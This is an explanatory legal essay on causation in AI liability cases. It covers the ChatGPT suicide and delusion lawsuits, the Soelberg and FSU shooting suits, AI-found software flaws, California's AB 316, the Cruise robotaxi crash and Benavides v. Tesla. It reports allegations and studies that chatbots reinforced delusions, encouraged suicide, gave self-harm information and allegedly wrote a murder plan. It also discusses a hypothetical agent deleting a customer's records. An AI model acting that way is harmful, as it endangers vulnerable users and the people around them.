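Another California case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), helps OpenAI less than it first seems to. Parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for the suicide of their 19-year-old son. The appeals court dismissed the claim, partly because of the First Amendment and partly because the suicide was not a foreseeable result of selling records. But ChatGPT wrote its replies for one boy who had told it that he was suicidal, whereas Osbourne's songs were the same for every listener and he did not know who was listening.

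Foreseeability may be the family's strongest argument on scope of liability. A suicide fits easily within the third Restatement's limit, because the risk of suicide is the reason to design a chatbot carefully for suicidal users. OpenAI had written rules for these conversations, so it would have difficulty arguing that it did not foresee them. Those rules also weaken its misuse defense. In California, a product maker can avoid liability for misuse only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a teenager's questions are not extraordinary just because they broke the terms of service.

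Some plaintiffs also rely on criminal law. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs petitioned the court to coordinate their cases. The petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and aiding suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the petition's eight cases include claims of negligence per se, which treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence. A law against encouraging suicide would be pointless if the suicide always cleared the person who encouraged it. But the families would have to show that such a law can apply to a company whose software wrote the words, and still prove causation.

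### Plaintiffs whose illness is part of the claim

Some plaintiffs' cases centre on an existing illness. In July, Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* on a disabled man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes what is probably the same lawsuit. The man says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that, because it lacked safeguards, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

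This is a clear example of an aggravation claim, but bipolar disorder makes the baseline hard to find. People with the illness have episodes of mania and depression with calmer periods in between, so a plaintiff needs to compare his episode with how it would have gone without ChatGPT, rather than compare the month before he used it with the month after. If his earlier manic episodes lasted about three weeks and this one lasted eleven, the extra eight weeks are a reasonable first estimate of the harm, unless he had also stopped taking his medication.

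Thousands of messages at four in the morning may be a symptom of mania rather than its cause, since people in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal. The timing helps to show which. If the plaintiff was already sleepless and making grand plans before the long chats began, ChatGPT probably did not start the episode, though it may have prolonged it. His lawyers would have a stronger case if he had begun to doubt a delusion and ChatGPT then talked him back into it.

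Causation can be easier to assess when the existing risk is a physical illness. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Her epilepsy does not excuse the advice, since only someone who needed the medicine could die from giving it up. Doctors also know far more about the effects of stopping such a medicine than about the effects of reading a flattering reply. The parents would still have to prove that she followed the schedule because of ChatGPT and would otherwise have kept taking her pills.

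The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, is at the other extreme. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

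If those facts are right, OpenAI cannot point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts, so the but-for claim looks easier to prove than in *Raine*. But teenagers sometimes hide an illness from everyone, and a lack of other known causes is only indirect evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. A conversation about Greek ethics is also less obviously dangerous than one about suicide. The family's case will probably depend on the period from late March, when they allege that Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

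Tech Justice Law filed two further suits at the same time, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. Unlike Adam and Mathias, they can tell a jury what they believed before the conversations and why they changed their minds. Their testimony is valuable evidence, although people can misjudge what made them ill.

### What the research can show

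Many vulnerable people use ChatGPT. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures do not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect, so a suicide after long conversations with it is not enough to prove causation.

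Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the medical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because psychotic patients have long had delusions about radios and televisions, and some of the 38 might have been just as ill without chatbots.

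*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight language models on the same 16 scripted conversations, in which a simulated user becomes steadily more delusional over 12 messages. In 51 of the 128 conversations, about 40%, the model never suggested help or tried to steer the user to safety. The models did worse when the user only hinted at a delusion or a dangerous plan.

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and compared the 9,000 answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots did not directly answer the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but they were inconsistent in answering medium-risk questions. The test used single questions, while Adam exchanged thousands of messages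 with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

These tests are good evidence of a fault. A court can use them to see how often a chatbot gives a bad reply, and a lawyer could run similar tests on a corrected model to show that the fault was avoidable. But a simulated user cannot become ill, so the tests do not show how much a bad reply harms anyone.

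In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Messages that declared romantic interest, or in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who talk for longer might reach stranger subjects. Since all 19 people had reported harm, the study cannot show how common such harm is.

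A randomised trial can test whether chatbots cause harm, but the largest early one did not measure delusions or suicidal thoughts. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, the researchers did not randomise how long people spent on it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. A direct trial of the claim in *Raine* is unlikely, because it would be unethical to give suicidal people a chatbot that researchers suspect of making them worse.

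Together, these studies make it plausible that a chatbot can worsen an existing illness (general causation). None of them measures how much more likely a suicidal person is to die after using a faulty chatbot than after using a corrected one, which is the figure that would help most in court. If the fault raised the risk by half, two in three of the deaths among the chatbot's users would have happened anyway, and a family with no other evidence would lose, like the patients in the hospital example. A family that can show how one reply changed what their son did next has better evidence than any of these studies could provide.

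### The San Francisco cases in December 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted the petition to coordinate the California lawsuits. The order covered 12 cases, including *Raine*, and paused them until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's father opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases.

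The San Francisco Focal reported on 1 December that the group had since grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman. The lawsuits commonly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). These are still allegations, and OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), saying that the first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

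The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If the courts agree, the strict product liability claims would fall away and the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They would have to prove causation either way.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight state attorneys general in October, after one by Florida in June. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can often win that kind of case by proving that the company misled the public, without proving why any particular user died.

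## When other people's acts come between the AI and the harm

In *Raine*, OpenAI can argue that Adam's own decision came between ChatGPT's replies and his death. In other cases, the person harms somebody else, as when a user commits a murder or a thief exploits a flaw in a website. Lawyers call both kinds of conduct intervening acts. The defendant's conduct can still be a factual cause of the harm, but the intervening act may put the harm outside the scope of liability.

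### When an intervening act ends liability

A defendant usually remains liable if the intervening act was foreseeable. If a careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg and a surgeon makes an ordinary mistake while setting it, the driver normally has to pay for the added harm too, because surgical mistakes are a foreseeable risk of injuring someone.

Courts are more reluctant to hold the first wrongdoer liable when the second person meant to do harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car, and a man named Duerr set off an explosion by throwing down a lighted match. He said he had been lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he had started the fire on purpose. The Kentucky court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had been malicious.

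The leak and the explosion were the same either way. Hart and Honoré, who proposed the idea behind the NESS test, defended this kind of distinction. They thought people trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed act intended to produce it, and normally look no further. But a crime can be as easy to foresee as a mistake. For example, a hotel clerk who gives room keys to anyone who asks should expect a theft.

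Courts therefore make an exception when the defendant had a duty to guard against the very act that occurred. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for two hours without locking the front door, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he was supposed to lock the door to keep thieves out. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), by contrast, a council's contractors burst a water main and made a house uninhabitable, and squatters later damaged it. The council was not liable for the squatters' damage because guarding the empty house was not its job.

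The third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. This rule gives similar results without a special exception. Theft is the main risk of leaving a front door unlocked, so the decorator would be liable under this rule too.

### The Soelberg murder-suicide

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his estate, says his mental health had been getting worse since 2018. In the months before the deaths he spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly told him that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him.

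Two estates have sued OpenAI. The federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is about Soelberg's suicide, and a separate case in the California state courts is about the killing of his mother (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A bank brought the state case as executor of her estate (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*).

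Soelberg's estate alleges that the murder-suicide would not have occurred "but for" his "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report a more specific allegation from his mother's estate, that the chatbot intensified his delusions and helped direct them at her.

The target of his delusions matters because a man can be paranoid for years without suspecting his mother. If the transcripts show that he first suspected her after ChatGPT suggested it, they are strong evidence that she would have lived if the chatbot had been better designed. If he already suspected her before he talked to ChatGPT, her estate has to prove that a better chatbot would have talked him out of it, or at least would not have made him more certain. OpenAI can point to his seven years of declining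 health before the deaths, and the estates can reply that he killed nobody in that time.

OpenAI could also argue that it is not liable because the killing was a deliberate crime. This conflicts with its first argument, because the more OpenAI emphasises his illness, the less the killing looks like a free and informed choice. The estates say he believed his mother was trying to kill him, and that ChatGPT had helped convince him. Someone who persuades a frightened man that his neighbour is about to shoot him cannot easily blame the man for attacking first.

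In *Lyons*, the killing came between ChatGPT's messages and Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI might argue that Soelberg killed himself because he had just killed his mother, rather than because of anything ChatGPT wrote. That argument would help OpenAI only if ChatGPT had not contributed to the killing.

The court has not ruled on any of this. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the similar state case, and he refused in April 2026. Hagens Berman accurately lists this as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but the decision was about whether the federal court should wait for the state court. The case has since moved to another judge, William Orrick, and the firm lists no later ruling.

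Seeborg's reasons still bear on causation. Courthouse News reports that he thought that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging violence towards others was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide by encouraging self-harm. He added that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. The company could therefore lose one case and win the other, even though the transcripts are almost the same.

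### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. He pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. In May 2026, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued Ikner and OpenAI.

Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), blames OpenAI both for what ChatGPT told the gunman and for failing to alert anyone. Her lawyers allege that ChatGPT answered his questions about guns, and PBS reports that he allegedly also asked when the student union was busiest. The lawyers also argue, as quoted by News From The States, that the conversations "fed his delusions" and emboldened him.

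According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's opinion piece *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that it is silly to imagine the shooter could not have carried out the attack without those answers.

The claim about information faces a strong but-for objection, because a determined attacker could have used a search engine if ChatGPT had refused to answer. The gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about a shotgun shortly before the attack, but the shotgun did not fire and he used a handgun instead. ChatGPT's advice about the shotgun therefore led to no injuries, which further weakens the claim, although the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had also discussed the handgun.

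The question about busy times could matter more to Joshi. Her husband, Chabba, worked for a catering company and was visiting the campus on business that day. If the gunman would otherwise have come at a quieter hour, Chabba might have survived, even if somebody else had died. But any student could probably guess that a building with restaurants is busy around lunchtime.

OpenAI cannot give the same reply to the claim that ChatGPT emboldened the gunman, because a web page does not respond to its reader or remember what he said last week. But that claim is much harder to prove. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* reports more than 16,000 interactions over about 18 months and notes that nobody knows how much they influenced him, if at all. That many interactions shows that ChatGPT had many opportunities to influence him, but also that he had many ordinary reasons to use it.

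### Would an alert have stopped the gunman?

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its argument that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi's lawyers argue that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT were alarming when taken together. In a passage of the complaint quoted by CyberScoop, they claim the conversations made it clear that he might have a plan and that it might involve his own university.

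Timing is a problem for Joshi. Her lawyers allege that the gunman reached a campus car park at about 11 o'clock, used ChatGPT there, and began the attack just before noon. An alert based on those last messages would have left less than an hour for somebody to review them and call the police, and for the police to find him. Messages from earlier months would have left plenty of time, but presumably gave less reason to call the police. To win on this point, she needs a message or series of messages that was alarming enough to justify a call and early enough for the police to act on it.

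She also needs to show that OpenAI had a duty to guard against violent users. If it did, a user's violence would not end its liability, just as the theft did not end the decorator's. The closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens.

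*Tarasoff* applies poorly to the Florida case. Four years after that decision, the same court held in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* that a county had no duty to warn the public about a released juvenile offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child. The people at the student union were not identifiable in advance either. A Florida appeals court also declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), though the legislature has since required mental health professionals to report some threats. Suzanne Adams was easier to identify, since her son allegedly discussed her with ChatGPT.

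If OpenAI had no duty to warn, the claim that it stayed silent would fail, but the claim that its product helped or encouraged the gunman could still proceed. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a negligent defendant can be liable even if another person acted later, as long as that act was reasonably foreseeable and the negligence contributed substantially to the harm. Joshi's lawyers argue that ChatGPT responded as it did because OpenAI had designed it to keep users engaged, even those who showed paranoia and hostility.

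OpenAI also has a free-speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has asked the court to reject it. No ruling on causation has been reported so far. At least two other people have sued OpenAI over the shooting, according to the Miami Herald and Sutton's (2026) *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

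A newer lawsuit would test foreseeability more directly. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If a chatbot did write a plan for killing a named man, its developer could not plausibly claim that the user's intent was impossible to recognize.

### Old flaws and new tools

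Software flaws produce longer chains of human acts between the AI and the harm. Suppose researchers use an AI tool to audit a programming language that runs millions of websites, and find several serious flaws that are ten years old. They report the flaws privately to the language's maintainers, who start work on fixes.

News of the flaws leaks before the fixes are ready. The maintainers hurry to publish the fixes, and some website owners take their sites offline for a day because they fear being attacked before they can install them.

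The causal chain runs from the programmers who wrote the faulty code to the researchers who used AI to find the flaws, then to the leak, the fixes and the website owners' hurried responses. An attack would add a criminal at the end. Every earlier step could be a factual cause of the attack, but the law would treat the people behind those steps very differently from one another.

The researchers and the AI developers have the best defence. Looking for flaws and reporting them to people who can repair them is careful behaviour, so a claim against the researchers or developers would fail for lack of fault before a court had to consider intervening acts. A person who carelessly leaked the news has a weaker defence. The main reason to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready is to prevent attacks by people who learn of it too early, so under the Restatement's rule such an attack would not put the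 harm outside the scope of the leaker's liability.

A website owner who ignored the fixes for a month would resemble the decorator. If customers trusted a shop with their data, the shop had to guard against thieves and could not avoid liability just because a thief took the data. The programmers who wrote the language would be harder to sue, especially if they gave it away under a licence that disclaimed liability.

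Even if no attack comes, the owners who took their sites offline as a precaution lose business. A sensible reaction to danger does not usually end the liability of whoever created it. In *Jones v Boyce* (1816), a passenger broke his leg jumping from a coach that seemed about to overturn. The coach owner was liable even though the passenger would have been unhurt if he had stayed in his seat. A website owner who lost a day's sales could rely on the same principle, but the claim would probably fail because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses.

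### When a hurried patch causes an outage

A hurried patch can also break a working system. Suppose outages hit a government agency, an airline and a bank in the same week, while many organisations are rushing to fix flaws that AI tools have found. Some people suspect AI caused all three. An official says a hurried patch for one of these flaws brought down the agency's systems. The airline reports only a network fault, and the bank says AI did not cause its outage.

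Only the agency's outage has been officially linked to patching. The bank could truthfully deny that AI caused its outage even if an engineer had broken a system while repairing a flaw that an AI had found, but that possibility is not evidence of a link. A passenger stranded by the airline's fault could not prove factual cause just by showing that other organisations had problems in the same week.

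If the official is right, the AI's discovery of the flaw was probably a but-for cause of the agency's outage on that date, because nobody would have installed that patch without it. The patch was also foreseeable, since the purpose of looking for flaws is to repair them. If an engineer skipped the usual tests, that was also a cause, and the engineer's employer would be easier to hold responsible than the AI developer. However, skipping tests can be reasonable when an attack is likely before they are finished.

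### Does finding a flaw sooner cause harm or prevent it?

The baseline for any of these complaints is a world in which the flaw was still there and someone, possibly a thief, might have found it later.

Suppose a software flaw affects 1,000 online shops. If thieves find it first, they rob all 1,000. If a researcher finds it first with an AI tool, the software's maker publishes a fix. Thieves learn from the fix where the flaw was, and they rob the 150 shops that are slow to install it. With these invented figures, publishing the fix prevents more harm than it causes if thieves had more than a 15% chance of finding the flaw on their own.

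Before capable AI tools existed, the chance that someone else would find any one flaw could be quite low. Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance of discovery would be about 11% after two years and 16% after three. The estimate leaves out flaws that only thieves found, because thieves do not publish their discoveries. Thieves now have AI tools too, so an old flaw is probably less likely to stay hidden than it was in 2017. That strengthens the case for finding flaws sooner, if people can install the fixes in time.

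Publishing the fix could be a but-for cause of the loss suffered by any one of the 150 shops, even though it prevented more harm than it caused overall. If nobody had published the fix, thieves would have had only a 16% chance of finding the flaw within three years, so the shop would probably have escaped robbery for that long. The shop should still lose a claim against the software's maker for publishing, because publishing a fix in good time is reasonable. It might have a better claim over the original coding error.

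The timing of reports also affects how much harm the patching does. If researchers report hundreds of flaws at once, engineers may have to choose between leaving some unrepaired and installing patches without testing them properly. Reporting the flaws more slowly might prevent some outages, but it would leave each flaw open for longer.

### Can the AI's own act break the chain?

AI agents now carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, so a company may argue that its agent was the intervening actor. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, blocks the simplest version of this argument. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

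Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy a database it shares with a customer, and the agent deletes the customer's records. AB 316 stops the company from arguing, as a defense, that the agent acted on its own. The company can still offer evidence on causation, for instance that a disk failure had already destroyed the records. It can also argue that the customer was partly at fault for giving the agent permission to delete files.

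The law also allows evidence on foreseeability, which could let a defendant make much the same argument that the law forbids. Saying "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete the records" is close to saying "the agent did it by itself". Much depends on how specifically the court describes what was foreseeable. A company may have been unable to predict the exact reason for the deletion, but if it gives software the power to delete files, it can foresee that the software may delete the wrong ones.

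AB 316 concerns the AI's actions, so OpenAI can still argue that a person's actions, such as Soelberg's killing of his mother or a suicide, ended its liability. It could not defend those cases by saying that ChatGPT chose its own words.

English law has no similar statute. In its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system with a child. English courts have often held adults liable when a child's act came between their carelessness and the harm. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a four-year-old wandered out of a nursery school and onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The council that ran the school was liable because it should have kept the boy off the road. The court did not treat the boy's decision to walk out as a free and informed act that ended the council's responsibility.

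By the same reasoning, a company that deploys an AI agent without proper supervision should not escape liability because the agent did something foolish. But the comparison does not make the company liable for everything the agent does. Under English law, parents are not automatically liable for harm their children cause; the claimant has to show that the parents were careless. If a company had tested and supervised its agent properly, a claimant who relied on this comparison would lose.

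The comparison with a child is also less convincing for more capable systems. Most adults know roughly what a four-year-old might do near a road, while even experts may not know how a new AI agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that can do a skilled worker's job for a day looks more like an employee. Employers in England are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work even if the employer took every care, so this comparison would help claimants more. But the rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a legal person.

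## Dividing one injury among several causes

When several people caused the same harm, a court has to decide how much each of them pays. The tests for factual cause cannot settle this, because two drivers can both be but-for causes of a collision even if one was slightly careless and the other was drunk.

Courts usually first ask whether the harm is divisible, meaning that the evidence gives a reasonable basis for saying which part each defendant caused. If one company's delivery robot dents the left side of a parked van and another company's robot scratches the right side, each company pays for the damage its robot caused. If the two robots together push the van into a canal, the harm is indivisible because there is no reasonable basis for dividing the loss between them.

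For indivisible harm, most American courts use comparative fault. The jury assigns a percentage of the responsibility to everyone whose carelessness contributed, including the injured person, and her damages fall by her own percentage. Under several liability, each defendant owes only his own share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect everything except her own share from any one defendant, who can then try to recover part of it from the others.

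Suppose a pedestrian's injuries cost $1 million. The jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to a speeding driver, 30% to the developer of his car's faulty braking software, and 10% to the pedestrian, who stepped out without looking. The driver has only $50,000. Under several liability, she collects his $50,000 and $300,000 from the developer, for a total of $350,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect $900,000 from the developer. The developer can recover $50,000 from the driver and bears the other $850,000, nearly three times its share.

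Whether liability is joint and several matters most to a developer when the careless user of its product has no money, and the rule varies by jurisdiction. English law makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible injury. California does so for losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering. Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes producers jointly and severally liable. It also does not let producers reduce their liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm.

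### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. They make it possible to separate the crash into stages.

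| Stage | What happened | Could a better robotaxi have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her | 21.7 mph, without braking first | No |
| The robotaxi hits her and runs over her | 18.6 mph, about 2.9 seconds later | Disputed |
| The robotaxi drags her | About 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph | Yes |

The dispute over the second stage is about whether to compare the robotaxi with an ordinary human driver or with a computer that brakes as fast as its hardware allows. Cruise looks blameless only in the first comparison. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian, and that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to Exponent's calculation that the robotaxi would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered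 its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

Koopman adds that the robotaxi was speeding up towards the crossing while the pedestrian was still walking across its lane. That may have broken a California traffic rule, though she had left the lane before the Nissan hit her.

The third stage reflects much worse on Cruise. The car's sensors lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, so its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this. The car set off again within a tenth of a second and stopped only when its wheels began to turn at different speeds. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have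 driven on without investigating.

### Which injuries did each stage cause?

The official documents distinguish the cars' movements much more clearly than the injuries. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California Department of Motor Vehicles found only that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Neither the order nor the federal regulator's settlement with Cruise attributes any particular injury to any stage of the incident.

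A contractor who photographed the street that night found blood and pieces of skin, and a trail of blood along the car's path. This evidence suggests that the dragging hurt her, but someone already bleeding from two impacts might also have left a trail. A court would have needed her doctors to explain which wounds came from scraping along the road and which from the cars' impacts.

If they could not do so, the harm from the last two stages might have been indivisible in practice. American courts generally expect a defendant who wants to pay for only part of an injury to prove which part that is. Cruise could then have faced a claim for the second stage even though its fault there was doubtful.

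Dividing the injury into stages would not have given each defendant a separate part, either. The Nissan's driver was a but-for cause of all three stages, and being hit again is a foreseeable result of being knocked into traffic. That driver might therefore have owed something for the dragging too, while Cruise owed nothing for the first impact. Under the third Restatement of Torts, a court in such a case first divides the damages by causation, then applies comparative fault to each part.

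The pedestrian's own conduct would also have counted, because she had crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The police cited both her and the Nissan's driver, whom they considered "most at fault". A jury could reasonably have reduced her damages for the first impact but left those for the dragging intact, since the dragging had little to do with how she crossed the road.

No court had to divide the pedestrian's injury among its causes. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that Cruise settled with her for $8 million.

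### What Cruise left out of its reports

Federal rules required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. The *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that neither the company's one-day report nor its ten-day report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it to the agency in a written report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

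More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. The paralegal who drafted the one-day report did not know about the dragging, and nobody who reviewed the draft raised it.

Cruise sent NHTSA a complete video the day after the crash. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the complete version but that a poor internet connection may have hidden the end. It found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators. But Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and accepted a criminal charge for it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District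 of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have occurred but for the hit-and-run driver. Koopman calls a similar statement "narrowly true". But the dragging would not have occurred without the robotaxi's mistakes either. Cruise had told regulators about the stage of the accident it did not cause and omitted the dragging, for which it was most clearly responsible.

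The fines came to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. It also paid California's utilities commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.

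All three fines were for what Cruise failed to disclose, so the authorities did not have to decide how much harm the dragging had done. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit partly on safety grounds, but the increased risk from the pullover was enough to justify that. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts that General Motors eventually closed the company.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

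Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* explains that the Tesla pushed the Tahoe into the couple, and that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. The harm was indivisible because it came from a single crash, and no doctor could attribute one of Angulo's injuries to the dropped phone and another to the software.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes the plaintiffs' claim against the company. The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

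Each feature implies a different baseline. The right kind of automatic braking might have stopped the car regardless of what McGee did. The block would have left him driving an ordinary car, so it would have helped only if he had then kept his eyes on the road when he dropped the phone. The camera would have helped only if he had responded to an alarm in time.

The Chamber of Commerce replies that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The second point is a good argument that Tesla's design met the standards of the time, but a weaker one about causation, because a missing feature can be a but-for cause even if no other manufacturer offered it.

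In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the judgment against Tesla to about $243 million.

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Because Florida uses several liability, they could not collect his share, about $86 million, from Tesla. In a state with full joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed compensation for the whole loss, minus any credit for the settlement.

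The 67% and 33% record a judgement about responsibility, as does the 70/30 split between Meta and YouTube in the K.G.M. case. Another jury might have chosen 50 and 50 on the same evidence. The percentages do not measure how much of the crash each party caused. If the jury was right about causation, the couple would have been unharmed had either McGee watched the road or Tesla built the car properly.

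### The appeal and the punitive damages

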